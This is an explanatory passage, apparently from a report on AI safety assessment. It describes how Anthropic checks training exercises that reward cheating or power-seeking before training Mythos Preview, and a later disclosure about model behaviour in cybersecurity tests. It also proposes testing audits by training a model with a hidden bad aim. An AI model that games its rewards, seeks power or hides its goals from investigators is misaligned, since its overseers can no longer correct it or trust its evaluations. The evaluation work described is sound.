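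Training records can reveal risks that such tests miss. Anthropic checks whether its training exercises reward cheating or seeking power. It found and fixed many faulty exercises before training Mythos Preview, but it missed some and has not measured how well the check works. It also admits errors in training, monitoring and security that it thinks would be unacceptable with a more capable model.

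A good record in real use is valuable too, but it counts for less after a large jump in capability. Anthropic gave its earlier models' records less weight when it assessed Mythos Preview, because the gap in capability from the previous model was unusually large. New incidents can also change an assessment. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

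Outside evaluators should be able to see all this evidence, since a developer has a financial stake in the result. They can also check how well the tests work, for example by training a model to pursue a bad aim and asking investigators who don't know the aim to find it. If the investigators fail, there is little reason to trust the real model just because they found nothing wrong with it.
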